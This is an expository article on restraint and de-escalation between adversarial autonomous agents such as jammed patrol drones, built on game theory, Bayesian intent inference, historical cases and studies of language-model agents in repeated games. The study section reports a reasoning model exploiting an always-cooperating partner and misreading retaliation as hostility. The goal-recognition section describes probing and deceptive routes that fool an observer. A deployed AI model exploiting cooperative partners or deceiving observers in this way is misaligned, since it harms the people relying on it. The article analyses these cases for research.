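# De-escalation and restraint in autonomous agents that meet adversarial agents

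## Why restraint is hard between opposing machines

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without a person approving each one. When two agents with opposed owners meet, each is adversarial to the other, meaning that their goals conflict at least partly and neither side controls the other's owner. The central problem is how each agent can judge what the other intends, and show what it will refrain from doing, before one of them does damage that neither owner wanted. Political scientists and economists developed much of the theory for states during the Cold War, and computer scientists have since applied parts of it to software.

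Suppose two armed patrol drones, A and B, from rival states meet at a disputed line over the sea. Each can attack, hold its position or withdraw. Jamming has cut both drones' links to base, so neither can receive orders, and they share no radio procedure. Each has a camera, a radar, a gun and the instructions its owner loaded before take-off.

Restraint means not taking a harmful action that is available and might bring an advantage. A drone that doesn't fire because it has run out of ammunition is not showing restraint. Escalation is a rise in the harm, or the risk of harm, that the parties impose on each other, and de-escalation is a fall. If A moves 500 metres closer with its gun trained on B, the encounter has escalated because the risk has risen, even though nobody has been harmed yet.

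### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a party chooses it knowing the risks. In 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that this might bring the United States into the war, because its admirals expected to starve Britain out first.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. In the autumn of 1950, for example, American-led forces drove north through Korea. American officials had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it, and China's attempts to signal that it would were too faint. China entered the war, which continued for more than two years afterward.

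Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

At the disputed line, A might fire because its owner wants the line. It might also move closer for a better camera angle and trigger B's rule for incoming attacks, or fire because a sensor fault made a gull look like a missile. Threats can deter the owner who wants the line, but they don't prevent the other two cases. The second requires giving B information about what A is doing, and the third requires better engineering of A. These remedies can also conflict. Keeping weapons at high readiness to deter an attack makes accidents more likely, and reassurance that clears up a misunderstanding may lead an aggressor to conclude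 that the other side would rather not fight.

Autonomy adds a case that is hard to classify as either inadvertent or accidental escalation. A drone can do exactly what its software prescribes and still do something its commander would never have wanted from a pilot in the same situation. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this risk. The case is best counted as inadvertent, because nothing malfunctioned and the drone was deliberately launched with those rules. The same paper argued that people can act on a loose order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and that machines cannot. That claim about ability is now outdated, since current language models cope with looser instructions, but the argument behind it holds up better. Whoever sends an autonomous craft into a crisis is committed to rules loaded before launch,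 which keep running after the situation has changed.

*Wars Are Not Accidents* is sceptical about escalation that nobody chose. It accepts that incidents can push a crisis upward, but finds few wars that began without the authorisation of political leaders. The London raid fits this reading, since a navigation error led to a bombing campaign only because two governments chose to respond. But the argument assumes that somebody is there to choose. CNAS worries about combat so fast that a minor blunder spirals before people can step in, and in that case the historical record is a weaker guide than it looks. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague research centre HCSS, argues that escalation feeds itself once it has started, whatever the trigger, because not losing becomes a goal of its own. Although a drone has no pride to defend, its owner's pride can still affect the next set of instructions it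 receives.

### Two games at the disputed line

If we ignore withdrawal for now, each drone either holds or attacks. Game theorists have two standard models for this kind of choice, and what restraint requires depends on which one applies. The numbers below are payoffs to A's owner, and higher is better. B's owner faces the same table.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks, B holds | 5 | 3 |
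| Both hold | 3 | 5 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| A holds, B attacks | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking is better for A whatever B does. It earns A 5 instead of 3 if B holds, and 1 instead of 0 if B attacks. B's owner reasons the same way, so both attack and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by holding. Knowing more about B would not change A's choice. If p is the probability that B holds, then holding earns A an average of 3p while attacking earns 4p + 1, which is larger for every p.

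The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Only the top two payoffs have changed places, but now A's best move depends on what B does. If p is the chance that B will hold, holding earns A 5p and attacking earns it 2p + 1, so A should hold whenever it thinks p is greater than one in three. Both holding and both attacking are stable outcomes, so the two machines can end up attacking each other even though both would prefer that they both hold.

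*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma by the players' motives for defecting. In the stag hunt, the only motive is defensive: a player fears that someone else will defect. The prisoner's dilemma adds an offensive motive, because a player gains by exploiting a peaceful partner.

Which game the drones are in depends on what their owners want, not on the hardware. If shooting down B opens the line and blinds the rival's patrol, and A's owner expects no reprisal and no second meeting, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both owners want a quiet line, and the diplomatic harm from shooting down a drone exceeds anything gained by it, the only reason to fire is to avoid being shot first, and the game is a stag hunt. Repetition moves the first case towards the second, although misread moves complicate this a good deal. Patrol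 drones may meet every week, and Jervis notes that defection is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in one played indefinitely.

Even in the stag hunt, fear can be the main reason a drone shoots. Jervis holds that the potential loss from being exploited drives the problem more than anything else, and the arithmetic supports this. If a drone that holds its fire while the other shoots gets −5 instead of 0, A should hold only if it puts the probability that B will hold above three in four. A suspicion of slightly more than one in four that B's owner wants to take the line is then enough to make A shoot, even though A's owner doesn't want to take it, and B's owner can make the same calculation about A.

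Reducing the loss from being cheated makes restraint easier, because a party that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a fragile one has to decide at once. A drone fast enough to get away can limit its loss to the value of the line by withdrawing. Uncrewed drones should generally make waiting easier, since nobody dies if restraint fails. In Jervis's account, the best situation is one where being cheated does little harm and a breakdown of cooperation does a lot. Expendable machines meet the first condition but undermine the second, because they also make a fight less harmful.

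The owner may also never consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that ranked the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that Britain should build, but it left out the case in which neither side built. Someone who writes a table of outcomes for a drone can likewise leave out the case in which both sides hold back.

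### The security dilemma

Even if both owners want quiet, they still have to protect their drones. This creates a security dilemma, in which many of the steps one party takes to make itself safer make the other less safe. Jervis's standard example is the British navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open but which unavoidably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or trade.

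Suppose that at the disputed line, A switches on its tracking radar so that it will have warning if B fires. Drones also track a target before firing at it, so B climbs to a position where it would be harder to hit. That position is also better for shooting, so when A's software detects the climb, it raises its estimate of the chance that B will attack. Both drones are working properly and have acted only to protect themselves, but each step has increased the risk.

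Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If whoever shoots first usually wins, waiting for clear evidence is dangerous, and he compares this to a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. Two lightly built drones at close range are probably in much the same position. The second is whether defensive equipment looks different from offensive equipment. If it does, peaceful parties can recognise each other, and the dilemma nearly disappears.

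Diplomats between the world wars debated the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons at length and mostly failed to agree on it. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that a blurred boundary still leaves clear cases on either side. For example, before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could fire while fleeing but could not start a fight. Fortifications are also clearly defensive, because they cannot move. A patrol drone can move and turn, so it falls in the blurred area.

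Two autonomous drones that look identical may run software with opposite rules about when to fire, and nobody can see the difference from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem in nuclear arms control. Inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for what an AI system will do.

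Still, it is sometimes a mistake to read a threatening move charitably. British governments of the 1930s, anxious not to repeat the spiral they saw behind the First World War, treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. Jervis uses the case to show that sensitivity to the security dilemma can do harm when the opponent really is an aggressor.

### What the drones lose without a shared channel

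A shared channel is a way to exchange messages that both sides can use and understand during the encounter. Two crewed ships at the line could use their bridge radios. A and B have no shared channel. Jamming has also cut their links to base, so their owners could telephone each other but do not know they have a reason to.

So if a gust pushes A across the line, A has no way to tell B why it crossed. It cannot apologise either. A captain whose ship fires by mistake can radio the other ship within seconds, disown the shot and offer to pull back, which gives the other captain some reason to hold fire. A also cannot promise to turn back if B does, even where both owners would have accepted that deal.

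It is unclear how much harm this does, because messages between adversaries are often cheap talk, which carries no penalty and binds nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, an attacker has reason to announce that it is holding, because it earns 5 rather than 1 if B believes it. The same temptation exists in the stag hunt, even though talk seems more likely to help there. A drone that has decided to attack out of fear earns 3 if the other holds and 1 if it does not, so it would also announce peace. Explanations and apologies probably lose less of their value, because they often contain details that the other side can check against what it saw.

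Despite the jamming, B can still see A's course, speed and distance, and which way its gun points. The rules set before launch also still apply, both those the owners agreed or published and those each loaded into its own drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that, for legal liability, only the inputs from before launch still count once a drone is jammed. Likewise, any restraint A shows at the line was already in place when it took off. The owners may also share expectations they have never discussed, such as that stopping short of the line will mean something to the other side.

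### Where opposing agents now meet

Uncrewed craft from opposing sides already fight each other. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) reported that on 12 September a Ukrainian drone boat sank a Russian one in the Black Sea with a 12.7 mm machine gun. *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) attributed the account to Ukraine. Sutton describes Russian drone boats as working closely with aerial drones that can oversee them and relay their radio links, so the duel is not evidence that the boats themselves decide whom to fight. He also thought the loss of one such boat insignificant in itself, because navies buy them to be expendable. Other navies are also moving toward using drone boats. In October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported a first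 deployment for the US Navy.

Building drones to hit other drones in the air has become an industry. *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026) described Ukrainian companies trying to make their interceptors faster. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) reported that outages in the Starlink satellite network threatened recent gains in interception rates.

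Autonomy is spreading in large part because links are unreliable, though it has not spread as far as in the running example. Valle (2026) wrote in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that people still flew the drones in Ukraine by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes one exception, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July while flying with no link to any operator. Its programmers had set it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering at the station.

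Opposing machines do meet, and some machines attack without supervision, but these are separate cases, and both come from a war in which neither side is seeking restraint. The disputed line is closer to the confrontations short of war that CNAS lists, where drones were involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. The 2023 collision between a Russian fighter and an American drone over the Black Sea is a similar case. People were controlling those drones. An encounter between two autonomous machines in such a confrontation is still a forecast, though a fairly safe one.

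The security dilemma applies almost unchanged on computer networks, where the agents are programs, because a program that scans a rival's network to see what might attack it looks much like one preparing to break in. Chan and Alden, in *Coordinating control*, a contribution to a publication for the 2026 G7 summit, expect that AI agents could run a whole cyberattack, from finding the weakness to writing the malicious code, without skilled operators. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that six cybersecurity agencies have warned about introducing agents into critical infrastructure and defence, which such an attack would target.

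Agents that bargain for their owners are the mildest case. GCSP's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from a Geneva policy centre, describes agents that choose courses of action for a user and interact with each other under minimal human supervision. When two of them negotiate a price or a contract, the harm is a bad deal or a failed negotiation, and restraint may mean not using a threat that would probably have worked. Unlike the drones, they can communicate in ordinary language, though most of their messages are neither binding nor verifiable. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also warns that large numbers of interacting agents may behave in ways that are hard to predict or control.

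## Inferring what an opponent intends from what it does

In the stag hunt at the disputed line, A should hold if B is likely enough to hold as well. Without a shared channel, A's software has to estimate that likelihood from B's movements and radar signals. The standard method, Bayesian inference, starts with a rough estimate of B's intent and revises it after each observation, based on how much more often a hostile drone would act that way than a harmless one.

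### A worked estimate

A's owner first lists the intentions that B might have. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose B is either hostile, and will attack if A holds, or harmless. The owner then sets a prior probability for each intention, which is how likely it is before B has done anything. If about one encounter in twenty at this line has ended in an attack, 5% is a reasonable prior that B is hostile. The owner also needs a likelihood for each act that A might observe, which is how often a drone with each intention would do it.

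Now B comes within 500 metres. Suppose that 80% of hostile drones come this close, but so do 20% of harmless ones, perhaps to take photographs. Then B locks its weapons radar onto A, as a drone does before firing. Half of all hostile drones do that, and only 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 encounters, these numbers remain after each observation:

| Observation | Hostile drones | Harmless drones | Chance that B is hostile |
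|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Close approach | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Close approach and radar lock | 20 | 3.8 | 84% |

The radar lock is much stronger evidence of hostility than the approach, because a hostile drone is 25 times as likely as a harmless one to lock on but only four times as likely to come close.

Whether 84% justifies shooting depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that, for A's owner, attacking a harmless drone is ten times as bad as holding while a hostile one attacks, because shooting down a harmless drone could start a war, whereas A is expendable. If q is the probability that B is hostile, the expected loss is q from holding and 10(1 − q) from attacking. Attacking has the lower expected loss only when q exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, so A holds. The threshold in the stag hunt came from the same comparison, but the two losses were much closer in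 size.

A holds fire by a fairly narrow margin. It would shoot if wrongly attacking were only five times as bad as wrongly holding fire, which would put the threshold at 83%, or if the prior were 10% instead of 5%. The owner chose both the ratio and the prior before take-off, so neither comes from A's sensors.

The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent, meaning that a harmless drone is no more likely to lock on when it is close. That could easily be false, since some drones may lock automatically onto anything nearby. If 10% of the harmless drones that come close lock on, the final figure is only about 51%. The calculation also leaves out A's option to hold for ten seconds and look again, which makes holding more attractive unless B could destroy A in that time.

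### Reading a destination from a route

The likelihoods above are invented, and a real owner may have few past encounters to count. For movement, though, software can calculate them from a map. Path-planning software takes a destination and finds the cheapest route to it. Inverse planning works in the other direction, starting from the observed route and finding the destinations for which it would be a sensible choice. In the version that *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used as a benchmark, a path becomes exponentially less likely as its length exceeds that of the shortest path to the goal. Multiplying by the prior for each goal gives

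P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−β × detour)

The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The detour is the distance B has flown, plus the shortest distance from its present position to the goal, minus the shortest distance from its start to the goal. β measures how closely the observer expects B to stick to the shortest route.

Suppose B is heading for either a firing position behind A or a weather buoy, and the prior probability of the firing position is 5%. From B's starting point, the shortest route is 10 km to the firing position and 8 km to the buoy. B has flown 6 km and is now 5 km from the firing position and 6 km from the buoy, so its detour is 1 km if it is heading for the firing position and 4 km if it is heading for the buoy. With β at 1 per kilometre, this route is about 20 times as likely if B is heading for the firing position as if it is heading for the buoy,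 and the probability of the firing position rises from 5% to 51%. With β at 0.1, which allows for a much less efficient flyer, it rises only to about 7%.

The 6 km already flown counts equally against both destinations, so it cancels out. Masters and Sardina (2019) proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that an agent's starting point and present position are enough to rank its possible destinations. In their example, airport security doesn't need to track the route of a passenger who criss-crosses the terminal to buy coffee and a newspaper. This suits a jammed drone, because its owner can calculate the probabilities for every point on the map and load them before launch.

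All of this assumes that B is nearly rational, meaning that it doesn't waste much distance, fuel or whatever else the observer counts as a cost. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) identifies this assumption as the basis of the cost-based approach. The observer also has to know what else B could have done, because an action is informative only by comparison with the alternatives (*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, 2026). If a storm has closed every other way home, B's flight past A is almost no evidence of what B wants.

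A harmless B can use the same mathematics to make its intent clear. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models the observer this way to produce plans whose goals are easy to infer. B's owner could pick a route that soon shows B isn't heading for the firing position, even if it takes slightly longer.

### Unfamiliar opponents, probes and deception

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that inverse planning methods typically consider only a finite list of goals or simple symbolic goals. If an unfamiliar opponent's purpose isn't on the list, the software will divide the probability among the purposes that are.

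At the disputed line, the most important purpose missing from the list is probably probing. B's owner might send B in close with its radar locked on and then turn it back, just to learn at what point A shoots. Suppose A's owner adds probing to the list with a prior of 10%, which leaves 85% for harmless drones, and estimates that 90% of probes come close and half of those lock on. The chance of a real attack given the same two observations then falls from 84% to 29%, and the chance of a probe is 66%.

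An opponent can also corrupt the likelihoods by probing repeatedly, because it produces the encounters that A's owner learns from. If drone after drone locks on and then leaves, the owner will reasonably conclude that a lock is often harmless. Once harmless drones appear to lock on 20% of the time instead of 2%, the original calculation gives 34%, and a real attacker could get much further before A reacted.

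Erratic behaviour can make an observer too confident about an opponent's goal. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) examined a widely used formula on a grid with three destinations. Their agent headed straight for one of them and then went round in loops. An observer should become less sure of the agent's destination as it loops, because looping brings it no closer to any of them. But the formula's probability for the favoured destination rose from 97% to 98%, or from 42% to 48% with a lower value of the formula's parameter β. When the agent zigzagged, the formula gave 98% to one destination and, a few steps later, more than 99% to another.

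They reduce β automatically when the route is inefficient for every destination at once. For each destination, the software divides the cost of the best route by the cost of the best route that includes everything observed so far. β is the largest of these ratios, raised to a chosen power. In the looping case, with a power of 2, the estimated probability of the favoured destination fell from 98% to 58% on the agent's next return and to 34% by the tenth, which is close to a random guess among three destinations.

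Masters and Sardina suggest that such a fall in confidence could flag possible deception, but it would catch only clumsy attempts. If B flies a perfect route to the buoy and turns towards A at the last moment, the largest ratio stays at 1 until the turn, and the software is confident about the wrong goal. Some systems avoid this by assuming that the opponent has whichever goal would hurt the observer most. This protects against deception, but an armed drone that always assumes the worst will not show restraint for long.

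### Two readings of the same hostile act

Even if B's radar lock is real and deliberate, B's motive may be unclear. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models of how conflicts arise, under which the lock has opposite meanings. In the spiral model, each side exaggerates the other's hostility. B locks on because it is afraid of A, and a threat from A would confirm that fear. In the model underlying deterrence theory, an aggressor underestimates the other side's willingness to fight. On that reading, B wants the line and is looking for signs of weakness, so backing away would encourage it.

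Jervis thought supporters of the two models disagreed mainly about what a particular opponent wants. In the terms used here, they disagree about the prior. An escalating exchange often fits both models, so more evidence may not settle the disagreement. For example, conflict between the United States and Japan grew steadily through the 1930s, as it would in a spiral, but Jervis thought it mostly revealed goals that were incompatible from the start, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China.

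On balance, he thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. Before China entered the Korean War, for instance, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that the Chinese understood they faced no threat. Afterwards, American leaders decided that only unremitting hostility could explain the intervention. They had in effect assumed that a frightened China was very unlikely to fight, so they took the fighting as proof of aggression.

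Software can pick up a similar bias from its data, even though it has no need to think well of itself. People notice threats more than cooperative acts, which are often undramatic. Jervis observed that scholars also study conflict more than peaceful dealings. A's owner needs to know how often harmless drones come close, but a patrol may never report a drone that approached and left, so the records may undercount them.

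Jervis argued that a state unable to resolve its uncertainty about an opponent should choose a policy that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. Such a policy would combine firmness with reassurance, though he conceded that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs how the crew came to identify the airliner as an F-14.

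The cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a military transponder code, an automatic radio reply that helps identify an aircraft, and reported an F-14. The airliner was sending only a civilian code, and the military signal may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. Crew members later reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's recorded data show it climbing steadily. The captain decided to fire within about 30 seconds of the first such report, less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

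The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, reviewed these errors and argued that none was likely to have changed the outcome. A fighter can send a civilian code, an attacker may choose to fly in a civilian air corridor, and a climbing aircraft can still attack. But these signs are evidence against hostility if they are more likely from an airliner than from an attacker. If each is only twice as likely from an airliner as from an attacker, and they are independent, together they divide the odds of hostility by eight, which would lower a probability of 84% to 40%.

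The aircraft's silence was also weaker evidence of an attack than it appeared. Crowe stressed that it ignored repeated radio warnings, but the investigators found that American ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, and that airliners normally carry no equipment to detect a targeting radar. An airliner was therefore fairly likely to stay silent too.

The crew's experience may also have given them a poor prior. Over the previous month, American forces in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and two to commercial ones. Anyone judging from those numbers would have underestimated the chance of meeting an airliner, because the count left out airliners that nobody had been worried enough to challenge. The threshold for firing was also low. After an attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, commanders had received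 revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, since "assumed hostile" was enough. If he was right, the starting assumption and the threshold for firing mattered more than the misread instruments. An autonomous system that read the ship's data directly would not have reported a descent, but with the same assumption and threshold it might still have fired.

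Each government then gave the account least favourable to the other. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and that the investigation contradicted him on both points. Iran accused the United States of shooting the plane down on purpose, a charge the investigators dismissed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

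### Can language-model agents tell who they are dealing with?

A language-model agent usually receives the history of an encounter as text and picks its next move without calculating explicit probabilities. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents treat fair and exploitative partners differently. Five small open models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one at the disputed line. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four partners. The partners followed fixed rules, either generous ones that sustain cooperation or extortionate ones that exploit it.

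The three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cooperated more with generous partners by 29 percentage points on average, ranging from 2 points for Olmo to 53 for Qwen3-8B. Their cooperation rate was also 49 points lower just after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The two instruction-tuned models, trained mainly to follow requests, barely distinguished between the partners. One of them, Llama, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which an opponent could exploit.

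Qwen3-8B's gap widened from 53 to 80 points when it received a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the best total. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model. Such a gap shows that an agent reacts to its partner, but not that it understands the partner, since an agent that only copied its partner's last move would also produce one.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines a model's beliefs more directly. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 50 games of the same dilemma against each of five fixed opponents. The opponents included tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning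 after each sentence and measured which opponent it had inferred it was facing and which move it was about to make.

| Opponent | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of best move before reasoning | Probability of best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Always cooperates | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Tit for tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |
| Random | 26% | 32% | 87% |
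| Grim trigger | 21% | 41% | 88% |

Reasoning made play worse against tit for tat, the opponent for which reading intent matters most. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer, it had held the right one earlier. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for an opponent that always defects. This closely resembles Jervis's spiral, with the model reading retaliation for its own defections as hostility. The problem is partly due to limited evidence, since the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the two opponents look identical. Language models also misjudge what a rival will do next in simulated nuclear crises, where the history is much less regular.

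The good score against grim trigger is misleading. Grim trigger behaves exactly like an opponent that always cooperates until someone defects against it, so the only way to tell the two apart is to defect, which ends cooperation for good. The model was mostly defecting by the later rounds, which is the best move left once the retaliation has begun. Identifying an opponent correctly doesn't guarantee restraint either. Once the model had recognised an opponent that always cooperated, it exploited that opponent, defecting almost every time by the last ten rounds.

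In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 3,950 games about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses all their savings with a probability that the players know. A fair share is 20 units.

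In 1,000 of these games, one model played with five scripted partners. The model played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the best response was to pay the fair share. When the partners never paid anything, the target was out of reach and the best response was to pay nothing, but no model did. Perfect play is a harsh standard, because a model that doesn't know its partners follow a script may sensibly pay for a few rounds to see how they respond. Payments made after the target had become impossible are harder to justify. After that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 0.1 units per game, while Qwen3-235B paid 12.1 and Grok 4.20 paid 11.1. Some of these payments may be due to arithmetic errors, since the models had to add up the pool themselves.

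The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that served them best. For four of the five, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what they paid across the games with fixed-amount partners. Playing against copies of themselves would have hidden this weakness. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games because Qwen3-235B usually stopped paying in the last round.

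## Finding mutual limits without talking

Even if A correctly judges that B would rather not fight, both drones need a limit at which to stop. If A's owner places that limit five kilometres beyond where B's owner does, two peaceful drones can meet in the strip between. Without a shared channel, they can settle on a single limit only through what they do and what each expects of the other. The economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

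### The meeting-place problem

Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. His sample came from New Haven, whose trains to the city arrive at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have answered differently.

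Two people trying to meet without talking must each predict where the other will go, while the other is trying to predict the same thing about them. They need a place so obvious that each expects the other to expect it. Schelling called such a place a focal point. It has to be unique as well as conspicuous. When people were given a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 who chose the house would all have met, but the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

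Focal points also work when the players' interests partly conflict. In one of Schelling's games, two players each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, the first player gets $3 and the second gets $2. If both choose tails, the prizes are swapped. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Sixteen of the 22 people in the first role chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in the second role, even though it meant the smaller prize. Given how the first players chose, heads was the better choice for a second player, with an expected payoff of 2 × 16/22, or about $1.45, compared with 3 × 6/22, or about $0.82, for tails.

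### Why limits settle on conspicuous lines

Another of the games resembles the drones' problem. Two commanders each want as much land as possible without a fight, and each must draw on a map the line his troops will occupy. The troops fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap between them. More than 60% of the players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. Of the 56 possible pairings among the other players, only one matched. The map also had several roads, but nothing on it indicated which one to use.

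A river also gives a retreating army a believable place to stop. Both sides can expect troops who fall back to the river to make a stand there, but if the troops retreat two kilometres beyond it, neither side has any reason to expect them to stop there rather than somewhere else. Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

Schelling's best-known example of a limit reached without talking is poison gas, which the main powers fighting in Europe during the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. "No gas" was a rule both sides could understand without discussing details, while a rule allowing some gas would have left each side guessing how much the other would accept, where and against whom. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons: if ten are acceptable, it is hard to see why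 eleven are not. The European powers had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925. Schelling thought it gave them a rule that each side could keep as long as the other did, but he didn't think their signatures explained the restraint.

An anonymous commenter on the blog Isegoria, which published extracts from the book, argues that artillery commanders preferred ordinary shells because gas depended on the weather and mostly forced the enemy to work in masks. If that is true, some of the apparent restraint was a lack of interest in using gas.

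The Korean War is stronger evidence of tacit limits. The United States had nuclear weapons but didn't use them, and it didn't bomb across the Yalu River into China. The other side didn't attack American bases in Japan or bomb the port of Pusan, which was vital to the American effort. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. Tacit limits can therefore contain a conflict without reducing the violence within those limits.

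A single breach can undo such a limit, partly because there may be no obvious next place to stop. Both sides would have to find a new limit while the fight is already escalating, and Schelling thought fear of this was one reason for keeping the old one. A breach also changes what each side expects in future. Schelling argued that if anyone used nuclear weapons in a limited war, it would be hard to believe they were still off limits in the next one.

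The victim of a breach may also respond by abandoning a different limit. Syrian artillery had often fired on Israeli military outposts, and Israel had replied with ground fire. When the Syrians fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel used aircraft. Schelling had heard that Israel's leaders thought a serious departure from routine by one side deserved a serious departure by the other.

### A median line for the drones

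Now suppose the owners disagree about where the disputed line runs. Their coasts are 100 km apart. A's owner claims the sea out to 60 km from its own coast, and B's owner claims 55 km from the other side, so the claims overlap by 15 km. A's owner might like both drones to respect a line at 57 km, but nothing distinguishes 57 from 56. Both owners can use a chart to work out the median line, which is 50 km from each coast. If A and B both turn back there every week, each patrol makes the next one easier to predict.

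This works only if both sides recognize the same line, which for machines depends on what their owners loaded before take-off. Suppose a row of buoys lies 47 km from A's coast, and B's owner has programmed it to stop at the buoys. B will then fly 3 km past the median line while following its instructions, and A will record a breach.

Each side must also be able to tell when the other has crossed the limit. Jamming often disrupts satellite positioning as well as radio links. If A's estimate of B's position could be wrong by 2 km, A can't distinguish a drone that turned back at the line from one that flew well past it. The buoys might then make a better limit than the median line, even though they favour B's owner, because both drones can see them on camera. Violations of limits on behaviour must be detectable too. "Never lock weapons radar onto the other drone" is a workable rule because A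 can detect a lock at once, whereas a rule allowing brief locks would need a time limit in seconds, which the owners have never discussed.

Finally, both owners must prefer the limit to having none. They do in the stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a limit doesn't change what either side does. Schelling added that a state may refuse even to discuss limits in advance, because a rival that fears any fight would be unlimited will behave more cautiously.

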